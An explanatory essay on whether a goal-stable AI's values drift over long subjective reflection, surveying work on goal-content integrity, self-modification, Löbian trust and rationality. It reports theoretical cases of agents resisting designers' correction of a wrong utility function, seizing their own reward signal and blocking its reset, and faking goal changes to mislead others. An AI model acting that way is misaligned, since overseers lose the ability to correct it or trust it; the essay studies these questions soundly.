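# Does more subjective reflection time make a goal-stable agent's values drift?

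## What do subjective time, goal stability and value drift mean?

A computer program that thinks much faster than a human brain could do centuries' worth of thinking in a few days. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, worry that the program's values could change along the way. They call this value drift. It matters for any plan to give a fast AI a hard problem and let it think for a very long time, because whoever receives the answer will want to know whether the AI still had its original values when it finished.

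### Subjective time

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original did. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain. It would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed of a brain, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem nearly frozen to such a mind. A teacup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would be about an hour and a quarter for the 10,000-fold mind, though Bostrom describes the fall as lasting several hours.

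Subjective time measures how much thinking a mind does by the number of years a human would need to do the same thinking. The speed-up factor is subjective time divided by clock time. A thousand subjective years take about 36 days at a factor of 10,000, and about nine hours at a factor of 1,000,000.

| Speed-up factor | Clock time for one subjective year | Clock time for a thousand subjective years | Subjective time in one clock second |
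|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 1 year | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 36.5 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours | 11.6 days |

The 10,000-fold speedup in the middle row would not violate the laws of physics. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, derives the figure from hardware that existed in 2025. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so a transistor can switch some ten million times per firing. Even if imitating one firing took a thousand switches in a row, the transistor would still be 10,000 times faster. The calculation leaves out the work of determining whether a neuron fires. It illustrates what physics permits and is not based on a design for such a mind.

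Subjective time here means the amount of thinking done, not how long a period feels, so a bored person's hour and an absorbed person's hour contain about the same amount. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if a machine runs the same computation in half the time, the subjective experience is the same in quantity and quality. Their proposition is about conscious experience, but the question about values requires only some count of the thinking done, not a view on consciousness. This count is rough for an AI that is not a copy of a brain. A program may do a human decade of arithmetic in a moment but be slow at something a person does at a glance, so it is safer to read figures in subjective years as orders of magnitude.

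Running an AI faster also differs from running more copies of it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter of Bostrom's book, contrasts the speed superintelligence with a collective one, which consists of many smaller minds working together. A thousand copies of an AI that each think for a year do a thousand years of work between them, but each copy has only a year in which to change.

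### What fills a subjective year

Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions kept happening at their historical intervals, but counted in digital time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. If digital minds run 10,000 times faster than human ones, an eighty-year human life spans 800,000 of their subjective years. Values might likewise change at a fixed rate per subjective year. But Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the consequences of fast computing, argues that a system can lose its identity because of how much it changes, not how much time passes. He says a system has a "change budget", the amount of alteration it can absorb and still be the same system in the ways that matter. Faster information processing strains that budget because changes accumulate sooner. How much a mind changes in a subjective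 year then depends on what it does with the year.

Suppose a large library puts an AI archivist in charge of its million volumes. The archivist's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to keep the library complete and legible. It runs at a factor of 10,000. During a subjective year it reasons about questions such as which bindings will fail next, and it takes in observations, such as a camera image of a damp wall or the text of a book it has not read. Some of this makes lasting changes to its memory or to its parameters, the numbers inside a trained network that determine how the network responds to any input. The archivist may also modify itself deliberately, by rewriting its planning software or even the statement of its goal.

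These four can occur in any combination. One archivist might spend a year proving the best way to pack shelves, delete its working notes, and end the year exactly as it began. Another might read ten books a week and adjust its parameters after each one. Both have lived through one subjective year, but only the second has experienced much that could change it.

The mixture shifts toward reasoning as the speed-up factor grows, because reasoning speeds up with the factor while news from outside still arrives at clock speed. If the library's post comes once a day, the archivist waits 27 subjective years between deliveries. A video camera that takes thirty pictures a second delivers one every five and a half subjective minutes, and at a factor of a million the wait between pictures is over nine hours. Faster cameras are of limited help. Sandberg notes that their images are dim and noisy, because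 less light arrives in each shorter interval and random fluctuation swamps the signal. A fast mind controlling a robot arm also waits a long subjective time for it to move. He expects the slow arrival of information, more than any shortage of computing power, to limit how quickly fast minds can make good decisions.

So a fast mind does far more reasoning per observation than a person does. *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Yudkowsky, takes this to an extreme. Humanity receives a picture from another universe, coded in flickering stars, and then waits ten years for the next one. Scientists spend each interval developing theories from the last picture, and by the third they have a workable physics of the senders' world. By the end, half a billion years have passed for humanity and three days for the senders, a ratio of about sixty billion to one. The story doesn't prove anything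 about real machines, but it illustrates how much thought could go into a single observation.

Stored text is an exception to the scarcity, because the archivist can read at its own speed. Reading a million volumes at ten subjective hours each takes about 1,140 subjective years, or 42 days on the clock. That reading counts as experience, which means taking in new observations, text or conversation. Reflection means reasoning over what the agent already has, and once the archivist has read everything, it has little else to do between deliveries. To the archivist, the people who might check on it are as slow as the deliveries.

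### Three meanings of "goal-stable"

Whether thinking could make a goal-stable agent's values drift depends on what "goal-stable" means, and writers use the idea in at least three ways.

Some people define a goal-stable agent as one whose final goals never change. Under this definition, the answer is trivially "no", because an agent whose values drifted after any amount of thinking would not have been goal-stable to begin with. This leaves open whether anyone could build such a machine.

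Stability by incentive means that an agent would refuse a chance to change its final goals. An archivist with this kind of stability would turn down an upgrade that made it care about museums instead of libraries. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a wide range of agents have a reason to refuse such changes, which he calls goal-content integrity.

Stability by mechanism means that the way the agent works also keeps its goals from changing by accident. Incentive alone does not ensure this. A person can be determined never to grow cynical and still become cynical without deciding to. The archivist might reject every proposal to change its goals, while thousands of small parameter adjustments, each made to improve its repairs, change them without any proposal for it to reject.

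How far a machine is stable by mechanism depends on whether its goals are separate from the rest of its thinking. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on whether advanced AI could fix values in place for millions of years, describes two possibilities. Designers might manage to keep an AI's goals cleanly separate, for example as an explicit utility function, a formula that scores each outcome. Learning new facts would then leave the goals unchanged. Or the AI might resemble humans, who seem to hold their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and new experiences might occasionally shift those values. Digital error correction, which finds and repairs damaged data, could preserve a written description of the values almost indefinitely, but according to the report, drift would still be possible. The working mind has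 to keep learning in order to act on the description, and it can move away from that description even while the stored copy stays perfect.

The substantive question, then, is whether an agent that is stable by incentive would also be stable by mechanism over a very long period of thought.

### Value drift and the changes that resemble it

Value drift is a change in an agent's final goals, or in what they amount to in practice, that the goals themselves did not call for. Many kinds of change in an agent's behavior fall outside this definition, and the archivist example can illustrate each.

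| What changes | What happens in the library | Value drift? |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | The archivist finds in the cellar a pamphlet it had listed as lost | No |
| An instrumental goal, pursued as a means | It stops rebinding books and starts scanning them, having learned that scanning saves more pages for the same money | No |
| Competence | A software fault makes it misread old typefaces, and misfiled books pile up | No |
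| A final goal, because the existing goals called for it | It takes on promise-keeping as a goal in its own right, so that other libraries will trust it with loans | No |
| A final goal, with no such call | It comes to value tidy shelves for their own sake and throws out torn books that spoil them | Yes |
| What a goal amounts to in practice | "Legible" comes to mean legible to the archivist, which recodes the collection in a cipher that no visitor can read | Yes |

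Changes in instrumental goals are the easiest to mistake for drift because, from outside, they look like a change of mind about what matters. Bostrom limits his argument to final goals because an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. He also lists cases in which an agent would change a final goal on purpose, and the promise-keeping archivist is modelled on one of them. In another, an agent might delete a part of its goals that takes a lot of resources to store and will almost certainly never matter. This does not count as drift because the deletion serves the agent's existing goals.

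The cipher in the last row is a reinterpretation, a change in what a goal is taken to mean while its wording stays the same. The *value drift* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI alignment, includes such cases. Its AI example is a system that begins to interpret its goals differently as it learns. The entry's definition is otherwise looser than the one above, because it covers changes in values over time in general and describes them only as often unintended.

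It is not always clear whether an agent's old goals called for a change. A commenter on *value drift threat models*, a LessWrong post about how an AI might lose its values as it improves itself, describes an agent that seems from outside to care less and less about its target as it gets smarter. From the agent's point of view, its goals haven't changed and it is only getting better at what it was doing before. The post also raises the possibility that an AI will notice its values shifting and consider the shift correct moral reasoning, as people now consider the process that turned their societies against slavery. Whether that is drift depends on whether the earlier values already included a willingness to be corrected by argument. Human values often seem to include this. Bostrom observes that people are often content to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they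 don't know precisely what those goals are. The archivist's goal, as stated, doesn't include any way to revise it.

Experimenters use a related term, goal drift, which *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. In that work, people assign the objective. Experimenters can record only the agent's behaviour, which rarely settles by itself which row of the table applies. Suppose a visitor finds a shelf of pamphlets gone. The archivist may have discarded them in the mistaken belief that another room held duplicates, sold them to pay for a roof that protects everything else, misfiled them, or stopped caring about pamphlets. One way to tell is to correct the belief or repair the software and see whether the archivist restores the pamphlets. If it knows what it has lost, could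 recover it without harming the rest of the collection, and still leaves the shelf empty, drift becomes the more likely explanation.

There are two opposed views on how long reflection affects an agent's values. One is that a coherent agent has strong reasons to protect its final goals, so after a thousand subjective years it would have better plans and more accurate beliefs but the same goals. The other is that trained systems have loosely specified values that are bound up with the rest of their thinking, so reasoning and experience can reshape those values, and they may move further the more the agent thinks.

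## Why would a coherent agent keep its goals however long it thinks?

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the case for stable goals with a story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die, and he can see that he would kill some of them if he took the pill. He decides based on what he cares about now, regardless of how satisfied he would be with his new desires afterwards.

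The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument a general form. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a tendency to protect their own goals. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent chooses between actions by predicting their results and scoring those results by the goals it has at that moment.
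2. Changing its own goals is one of the actions open to it, so it scores that action in the same way.
3. The main result of the change is that its future self will work toward something else, and will usually achieve less of what the agent wants now.
4. The change therefore scores worse than leaving the goals alone, and the agent leaves them alone.

Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity and considers it in one sense more fundamental than the motive to survive. A program can copy itself or move to another machine, so it has little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as some later agent pursues its goals. The archivist would let the library replace it with a better program that had the same goals, but it would turn down an offer to run forever as a museum curator, because its goals would change.

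In the transcript of a talk on his paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explains that an agent would take particular care over changes to itself because a faster algorithm or a subtle corruption of its goals would help or harm everything it does afterward. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before they change anything, and to write down their goals explicitly even if their designers left them implicit in complicated code. For example, a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion could turn a book-loving agent with unclear goals into a book burner. On this account, long reflection would make an agent's goals more stable, because the agent would spend some of the time finding out exactly what its goals are and protecting them.

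The argument applies to a coherent agent, one whose preferences fit together. Omohundro describes an incoherent agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would travel in circles, using up its fuel without ending up better off by its own standards. Such an agent has no settled standard for judging a change of goal, and it has a good reason to change. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove such inconsistencies, including those that nobody is exploiting yet, until it behaves as if it were maximising a single utility function. Bostrom is more cautious about a similar case, an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent. If it doesn't expect anyone to exploit the inconsistency, it loses little by leaving it there and saves the effort of fixing it. So an agent might think for a long time without becoming fully coherent.

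A goal system is reflectively stable if the agent that has it would leave it unchanged after examining it, even when able to change it. The archivist's goal is stable in ordinary circumstances because the archivist judges a change of goal by whether it would make the library more complete and legible, and caring about something else almost never would. The goal doesn't have to be good, since an agent that wanted to burn books would find its own goal just as stable. The argument also doesn't show that an agent that had already lost its goal would be irrational to carry on without it.

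### Three ways to score a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. Traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, so the agent never has to reason about its own parts. Everitt and colleagues let the agent change itself. At each step it chooses an action in the world together with the utility function that it will use from the next step on. Keeping its present utility function is one of the options. It then receives an observation and chooses again. The value of a choice has this form:

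value of a choice = expected (utility of the next step + γ × value of all later steps)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less the agent cares about each later step. The three agents fill in the formula differently:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have at that point.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present utility function, but it predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself.
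- A **realistic** agent also scores the future by its present utility function, and it correctly predicts that its future self will act on the new one.

Suppose the archivist will preserve 90 volumes if it keeps its goal. If it switches to the goal of counting blank pages, it will preserve only 20 volumes but count 1,000 blank pages.

| Type of archivist | Score for keeping the goal | Score for switching | What it does |
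|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 90 (volumes) | 20 (volumes) | Keeps the goal |
| Hedonistic | 90 (volumes) | 1,000 (blank pages) | Switches |
| Ignorant | 90 (volumes) | 90 (volumes, a wrong prediction) | Either |

In the model, the utility of a single step lies between 0 and 1. Dividing every number in the table by 1,000 would fit them into that range without changing any of the comparisons.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a utility function that gives every possible situation a score of 1. Its total is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest that the model allows, which comes to 100 if γ is 0.99. They give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command, it can set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. After that it has no reason to play chess, and it only needs to prevent anyone from changing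 the setting back.

They prove that modifying itself makes no difference to the value the ignorant agent calculates, so the agent is indifferent to changing its goal. The ignorant archivist might accidentally switch its goal to blank pages, expecting to preserve 90 volumes, and then preserve only 20.

Everitt and colleagues' result for the realistic agent concerns its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action given everything that has happened so far. If the initial policy is optimal by the realistic standard, then at every later step, whatever the agent has observed, its action is worth exactly as much by the original utility function as the one its initial policy would have chosen. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that are no worse by its original goal. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified.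 Everitt and colleagues show that all optimal policies are essentially harmless, even if the agent breaks ties at random.

An agent therefore needs more than intelligence to keep its goal. It also has to anticipate how a change would affect its future behaviour and judge the result by its current goal. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an earlier paper on the goals of advanced AI, discusses only agents that value states of affairs in the world. It excludes reinforcement learners whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, since these might take over their own reward signal.

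Not everyone agrees that such an agent changes its goal at all. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an agent that tampers with the memory unit recording its progress. They conclude that people were mistaken about its final goal, which was to get a high number into the memory unit. By the same reasoning, the hedonistic archivist's goal was only ever a high score, and preserving books was its way of getting one. It would then count as a goal-stable agent with a goal that its designers didn't intend, though the result for the library would be the same.

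### Why elapsed time does not appear in the argument

Everitt and colleagues prove their theorem about realistic agents by induction. They show that the agent is optimal at the start, and that if it is optimal at one step, it will be optimal at the next. Suppose the archivist has acted optimally by its original goal so far and is considering a new policy that would handle one possible observation badly, such as a report of damp in the east wing. The model gives every observation some chance of occurring, so the new policy has a lower expected score than the original one. An archivist that is still optimal won't choose the new policy, so it will still be optimal at the next step, where the same reasoning applies.

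At one decision per subjective second, an agent makes about 32 billion decisions in a thousand subjective years. The proof applies to the last decision in the same way as the first, whether they all take a thousand years of real time or, at a million-fold speed-up, about nine hours.

The induction only works if each step preserves the goal exactly. The proof gives no guarantee for a step that preserves it very nearly, and 32 billion very small errors might add up to a large one. It also depends on several assumptions about the agent and its surroundings:

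- The agent knows what each modification would do to its future behaviour. Everitt and colleagues name relaxing this assumption as an important next step.
- Nobody and nothing else changes the agent's goal, so there are no software faults and no arsonists.
- The agent's utility, and the observations it expects, do not depend on which modifications it has made to itself.

The model lets the agent modify itself in any way at any time. This makes it a harder test than reality in one respect, because a real archivist would have fewer opportunities to damage itself on purpose.

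The model's definition of self-modification is also unusual because it excludes learning from experience. A policy covers the agent's entire history, so a program that learns follows a single policy throughout, even as its behaviour changes. Everitt and colleagues point this out for Q-learning, a standard method in which a program adjusts its estimates of how good each action is. An archivist that adjusts its parameters after every book would not be modifying itself in this sense. Its goal would be safe only if its way of learning had been optimal by that goal from the beginning, which is a lot to assume of a system produced by training.

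*Understanding Trust*, a paper on self-modifying agents, argues that it is not usually plausible for one desirable property to persist in isolation, because every other property needed for the argument that it persists has to persist too. The archivist has to pass on its goal, its habit of judging changes by that goal, and its ability to foresee what the changes will do. A new version with the right goal but no foresight would be an ignorant agent and could lose the goal at the next rewrite.

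An agent that met all these conditions would also preserve its designers' mistakes. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist if its designers tried to correct a wrongly specified utility function. They also consider agents whose utility function is supposed to improve as they learn what people want. A realistic agent of this kind will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. For example, an archivist meant to learn from readers what "legible" means might settle permanently on its first guess.

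### Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

In the model, the archivist knows what each new version of itself will do. A real archivist would have to work this out, and it couldn't predict every action of a smarter version, or it would already be as smart. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, calls this problem Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent needs general reasons to trust its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

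Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 for an agent that acts only when it has proved the action safe. Such an agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another, and so on, like tiles across a floor. LessWrong's wiki entry *Tiling Agents* describes trust in this setting as the ability to prove formally that whatever later agents conclude will be true.

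Suppose the archivist proves things from a set of axioms T, and its proposed successor is faster but also uses T. The archivist would like to reason as follows. The successor will use a new solvent on the parchment only if it has proved from T that the solvent is harmless. Whatever T proves is true. So the successor will use only harmless solvents.

The difficulty is the claim that whatever T proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system such as T can prove the statement "if T proves S, then S is true", it can already prove S itself. The archivist can therefore vouch for a future proof that a solvent is harmless only if it can already prove that this solvent is harmless. To approve the successor, it would have to settle in advance every question the successor might face, which would make the successor pointless. It can't solve the problem by adding an axiom to T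 guaranteeing that everything the enlarged system proves is true, because by Löb's theorem the enlarged system would then prove every statement, including false ones. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares took up again in their 2015 paper on Vingean reflection.

A simple remedy is to give the archivist a stronger system than its successor's. If the archivist uses T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can only approve one that uses something weaker than T. Suppose the archivist starts a thousand levels above the weakest system and drops one level each subjective day by rewriting itself. It reaches the weakest system after a thousand subjective days, which is 2.4 hours of real time at a speed-up factor of 10,000.

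The number of steps does matter here, because at the bottom the archivist could no longer prove any new version trustworthy. Reaching that point would not change its goal. It could stop rewriting itself and keep its goal, or it could start accepting successors without proof, in which case the induction would no longer apply.

One partial solution, parametric polymorphism, leaves the number of remaining levels unspecified, so that every agent in the chain can have the same design. Another, from the LessWrong post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, uses agents that can "lose", for instance by letting a book burn. An agent X hands over to an agent Y only if the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. The handover takes a step, so if Y lost after, say, ten steps, X would have lost after eleven. That would contradict the proof, so neither agent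 ever loses, provided that the axioms prove only true statements. The person analysing the agents makes this assumption, and X doesn't have to prove it. X can also approve an exact copy of itself, because the copy can't lose in fewer steps than the original.

Other researchers have tried different kinds of reasoning. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject includes a 2015 draft based on paraconsistent logic, which tolerates a contradiction without making every statement provable, and a "preliminary attempt" from 2018 that replaces proof with probability. Abram Demski was still looking for people to work on the problem in November 2024. A commenter on his post, *Seeking Collaborators*, suggests assuming a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that always stays the same while the rest of the AI becomes very capable. An archivist built this way would never need to approve a new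 version of that part.

The Löbian obstacle is not evidence that goals drift, because real systems act without waiting for proofs, and people trust each other's reasoning without them. But the induction works only if the agent's trust in its successor is justified at every step, and nobody has fully explained how an agent that can rewrite all of itself could meet that standard.

### Changes that the old goal recommends

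Omohundro concedes that the argument fails in three situations, all of which arise because an agent's utility function is stored somewhere in the physical world. First, the utility function may refer to itself. In his example, an agent wants its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible, which it can best achieve by overwriting the function. Second, an agent may delete part of its goals to save storage. Third, it may add a taste for costly revenge and show this to its opponents to deter them.

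Bostrom's list is similar, but it includes an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate, and an agent that changes its goals because other people have preferences about them. His human example is a person who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. He also mentions an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might adopt an altruistic goal toward those agents, because this would be evidence that they had done the same for it. But Bostrom points out that it could get the same benefit by acting as if it had the altruistic goal.

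Everitt and colleagues exclude several of these exceptions by assumption. They assume that an agent's utility does not depend on its modifications, which rules out the goal that refers to itself. They also assume that its observations do not depend on its modifications, which rules out opponents who back off when they see the new goal.

Miller and colleagues develop the case of the watchful opponent, with blackmail as one example. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to burn 30 of the archivist's 90 volumes unless it hands over 10. An archivist that only counts volumes will hand over the 10, since keeping 80 is better than keeping 60, and the blackmailer can predict this. Now suppose the archivist changes its utility function so that giving in to blackmail is worse than losing any number of books, and publishes its code. If the blackmailer is deterred, the archivist keeps all 90 volumes. If the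 blackmailer burns the 30 anyway, it keeps 60. Judged by the old goal, the change is worth making as long as the chance of the blackmailer burning the books is less than one in three.

If the archivist kept its old goal and just refused the blackmailer's demand, the blackmailer would still see an agent that prefers 80 volumes to 60 and would expect it to give in. Miller and colleagues say that an agent should change its utility function only if it expects to do better as judged by the old one. In most cases, this requires that the agent care how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function. They add that the agent would do even better by faking the change, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Blackmail is also hard to define. A barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays is making a demand too, and an archivist that refused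 every demand couldn't hire a roofer.

The strength of this pressure depends on the other agents around it. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its goals, while one competing for survival with many equals might give up almost all of its original utility function. Time spent thinking in isolation adds to this pressure only insofar as the agent is preparing for future encounters. Solitary thought is more likely to produce the kind of change shown in another of their examples, in which an agent wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and something else if it is false. After centuries of work, the agent might settle the conjecture and start to behave quite differently. Its goal would be the same, though it might delete the half that no longer applies.

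An agent can willingly change its goal several times and end up with one it would originally have rejected. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants paperclips and forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. To make the alliance binding, each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally, expecting to get more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so they agree, and the agent that originally wanted paperclips now wants to rid the universe of them.

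Each change served the goal this agent held at the time, but the second went against its original goal. The induction fails here because the first change did not preserve the original goal exactly, and the agent based every later decision on the altered goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that when the agent first changes its goal, it could also give itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by the original one. But the agent changed its goal to win an ally's trust, and the ally will trust it less if the original goal still constrains how it can change.

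## Is an agent that abandons its goal being irrational?

Omohundro and Bostrom expect an intelligent agent to keep its final goals, because changing them would make it achieve less of what it wants now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require this. On their view, an agent can drop a goal deliberately, knowing what will follow, without breaking any rule about how to pursue its ends.

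### The timing problem

The argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of rationality. Means-rationality means adopting suitable means to one's ends, which matches the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). An archivist that wants to preserve books but stores them in a damp cellar fails at this. Ends-rationality means choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. An archivist lacks it if it counts blank pages expertly but has no reason to care about them.

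Bostrom's case for stable goals uses only means-rationality. He combines it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so he can't assume that a superintelligence would have good reasons for its final goals. Southan and colleagues accept this restriction and ask whether giving up a goal is irrational by the standard of means-rationality alone.

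In their example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she reconsiders this goal and abandons it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She never fails to act on the goal while she has it, because nobody offers her cake on Monday night and she no longer has the goal by Tuesday.

A well-known reading of the rule about means and ends helps Ronya. On this reading, which Way (2010) defends in *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason*, a person must either intend the necessary means or not intend the end. Someone who wants to catch a train and has to leave now can comply by leaving or by giving up on the train. They break the rule only if they keep the goal and refuse to leave.

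Gandhi may have other reasons to refuse the pill that would make him want to kill people. He presumably believes that killing is wrong, and he might be worse off as a killer. Southan and colleagues allow that such reasons could count. But Bostrom means his thesis to cover agents without moral beliefs or well-being, so it can't depend on these reasons.

### When does the agent count the loss?

The obvious reply is that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday, when she still wants to eat cake and can foresee that she will turn it down if she abandons the goal. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection, and another of their characters, Marian, shows it more clearly. In a simplified version of her story, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose the goal and never finish unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, but she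 doesn't press it.

Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational to get rid of something one will need later. If Marian threw away her paint on the first day, she would still want a blue wall on the second but be unable to paint it. They make an exception for the goal itself, because once Marian gives it up, she no longer has that goal to fail at.

Critics who discussed the paper online replied that Marian's mistake is to refuse, on the first day, a step she knows is necessary while she still wants the result. Failure itself doesn't make someone means-irrational, they argued, since rain could ruin the wall without Marian having made any mistake. *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, a philosophy paper on what rationality requires of people's intentions, quotes a rule from John Broome that supports the critics. Suppose that at a given time a person intends an end,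 believes it won't come about without a certain means, and believes the means won't come about unless she intends it then. Rationality requires her to intend the means at that same time. Marian meets all three conditions on the first day, and the rule has no exception for means that consist in keeping the goal.

Ronya's case is harder for the critics. She abandons her goal by deciding to, and once she has decided, she no longer intends the end, so the rule no longer applies to her. But until then she wants to eat the cake, and the story mentions no other desire that would favour giving up that goal, so the rule doesn't explain why she would decide to, even though it permits the decision.

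The two sides also count differently. Suppose Ronya expects to be offered cake once and won't replace her goal if she abandons it.

| What Ronya counts on Monday | If she keeps the goal | If she abandons it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, judged by Monday's goal | 0 | 1 | Keeps it |
| Failures at goals she has at the time | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Successes at goals she has at the time | 1 | 0 | Keeps it |

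The critics use the first row, and Southan and colleagues use the second. The third row shows that Southan and colleagues' tie depends on counting failures. If Ronya counted successes and could adopt a very easy goal instead, she would have a reason to switch, like the hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. Southan and colleagues don't have that kind of agent in mind. They claim only that abandoning a goal leaves none of the agent's goals unsatisfied.

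An AI that maximises a fixed utility function uses the first row by design, like the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. A rule of rationality that also forbade the change would make no difference to such a system.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what it means to have a goal. The critics think a goal must work like a desire, so whatever makes the agent pursue it would also make the agent reject a decision to drop it. In their view, an employee who tells her boss her goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, doesn't really have that goal. Southan and colleagues use "goal" for anything an agent pursues for its own sake, since a superintelligence might not care about its goals the way people do.

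The critics' point is persuasive for agents that rank future outcomes by their present values, and Southan and colleagues don't claim that such agents will give up their goals. They agree that keeping a goal usually makes it easier to achieve, so preserving it is usually rational. They deny only that means-rationality requires it. They also accept that particular AIs might keep their goals for other reasons, such as resembling humans in this respect or being unable to rewrite themselves. But those reasons apply to fewer agents than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to cover.

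### An agent with randomly drawn desires

Even if rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its desires, it may still make keeping them likely. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, studies this with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Her desires give a number to each way the world could turn out, and a higher number means that she likes that outcome more. Gallow draws the numbers at random under three conditions:

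- The expected number is the same for every outcome.
- Each number is as likely to be a given distance above that average as below it.
- Learning some of the numbers tells an observer nothing about the others.

In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The bias toward keeping her desires appears when she chooses in stages. Suppose she first decides whether to change her desires, and then picks prize *a* or *b*. If she changes them, she will certainly pick *a*, whereas if she keeps them, she will pick whichever prize she prefers.

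Sia predicts all this and judges it by her current desires. She compares the value she places on changing her desires and getting *a* with the larger of the two values she places on keeping them and getting *a* or *b*. The larger of two random values will probably exceed a third, so Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If all three values come from the same distribution, the probability is two in three, because each is equally likely to be the highest. With ten prizes instead of two, it would be ten in eleven.

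In this calculation, Sia may like or dislike changing her desires for its own sake. If she cares only about the prizes, she never has a reason to change. Half the time she prefers *b* and wants to keep her desires, and the other half she prefers *a* and doesn't mind whether they change.

Sia judges the future by the desires she has when she chooses, so the model relies on the scoring method that Southan and colleagues question. It also doesn't show that every agent would keep its desires. In one of Gallow's counterexamples, Sia wants only to push a left-hand button as many times as possible. Pushing it makes her want only to push the right-hand button, and pushing that one makes her want to push the left again. If she protected her original desire by leaving the left button alone, she would never get what she wants. By letting her desires change back and forth, she can push the left button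 every second turn.

Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that most agents would pursue, which also includes survival and resources. But he draws only a weak conclusion from his result. He assigns probabilities to Sia's desires but not to the decisions she might face, so he can't say how often the bias would matter. He also warns that a choice can be more likely than any alternative and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Similarly, suppose there are two prizes and Sia can change her desires in ten different ways, each leading to a fixed prize. If the values she places on the outcomes all come from the same distribution, she has a one in six chance of keeping her desires and a one in twelve chance of making any particular change.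 She will probably change her desires, even though keeping them is her most likely single choice.

Protecting a goal also takes time. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take. Similarly, an archivist that checked every parameter adjustment for damage to its goal would have less time for the books. The goal's survival would be useful to the archivist, but that doesn't settle how much time it would put into protecting the goal.

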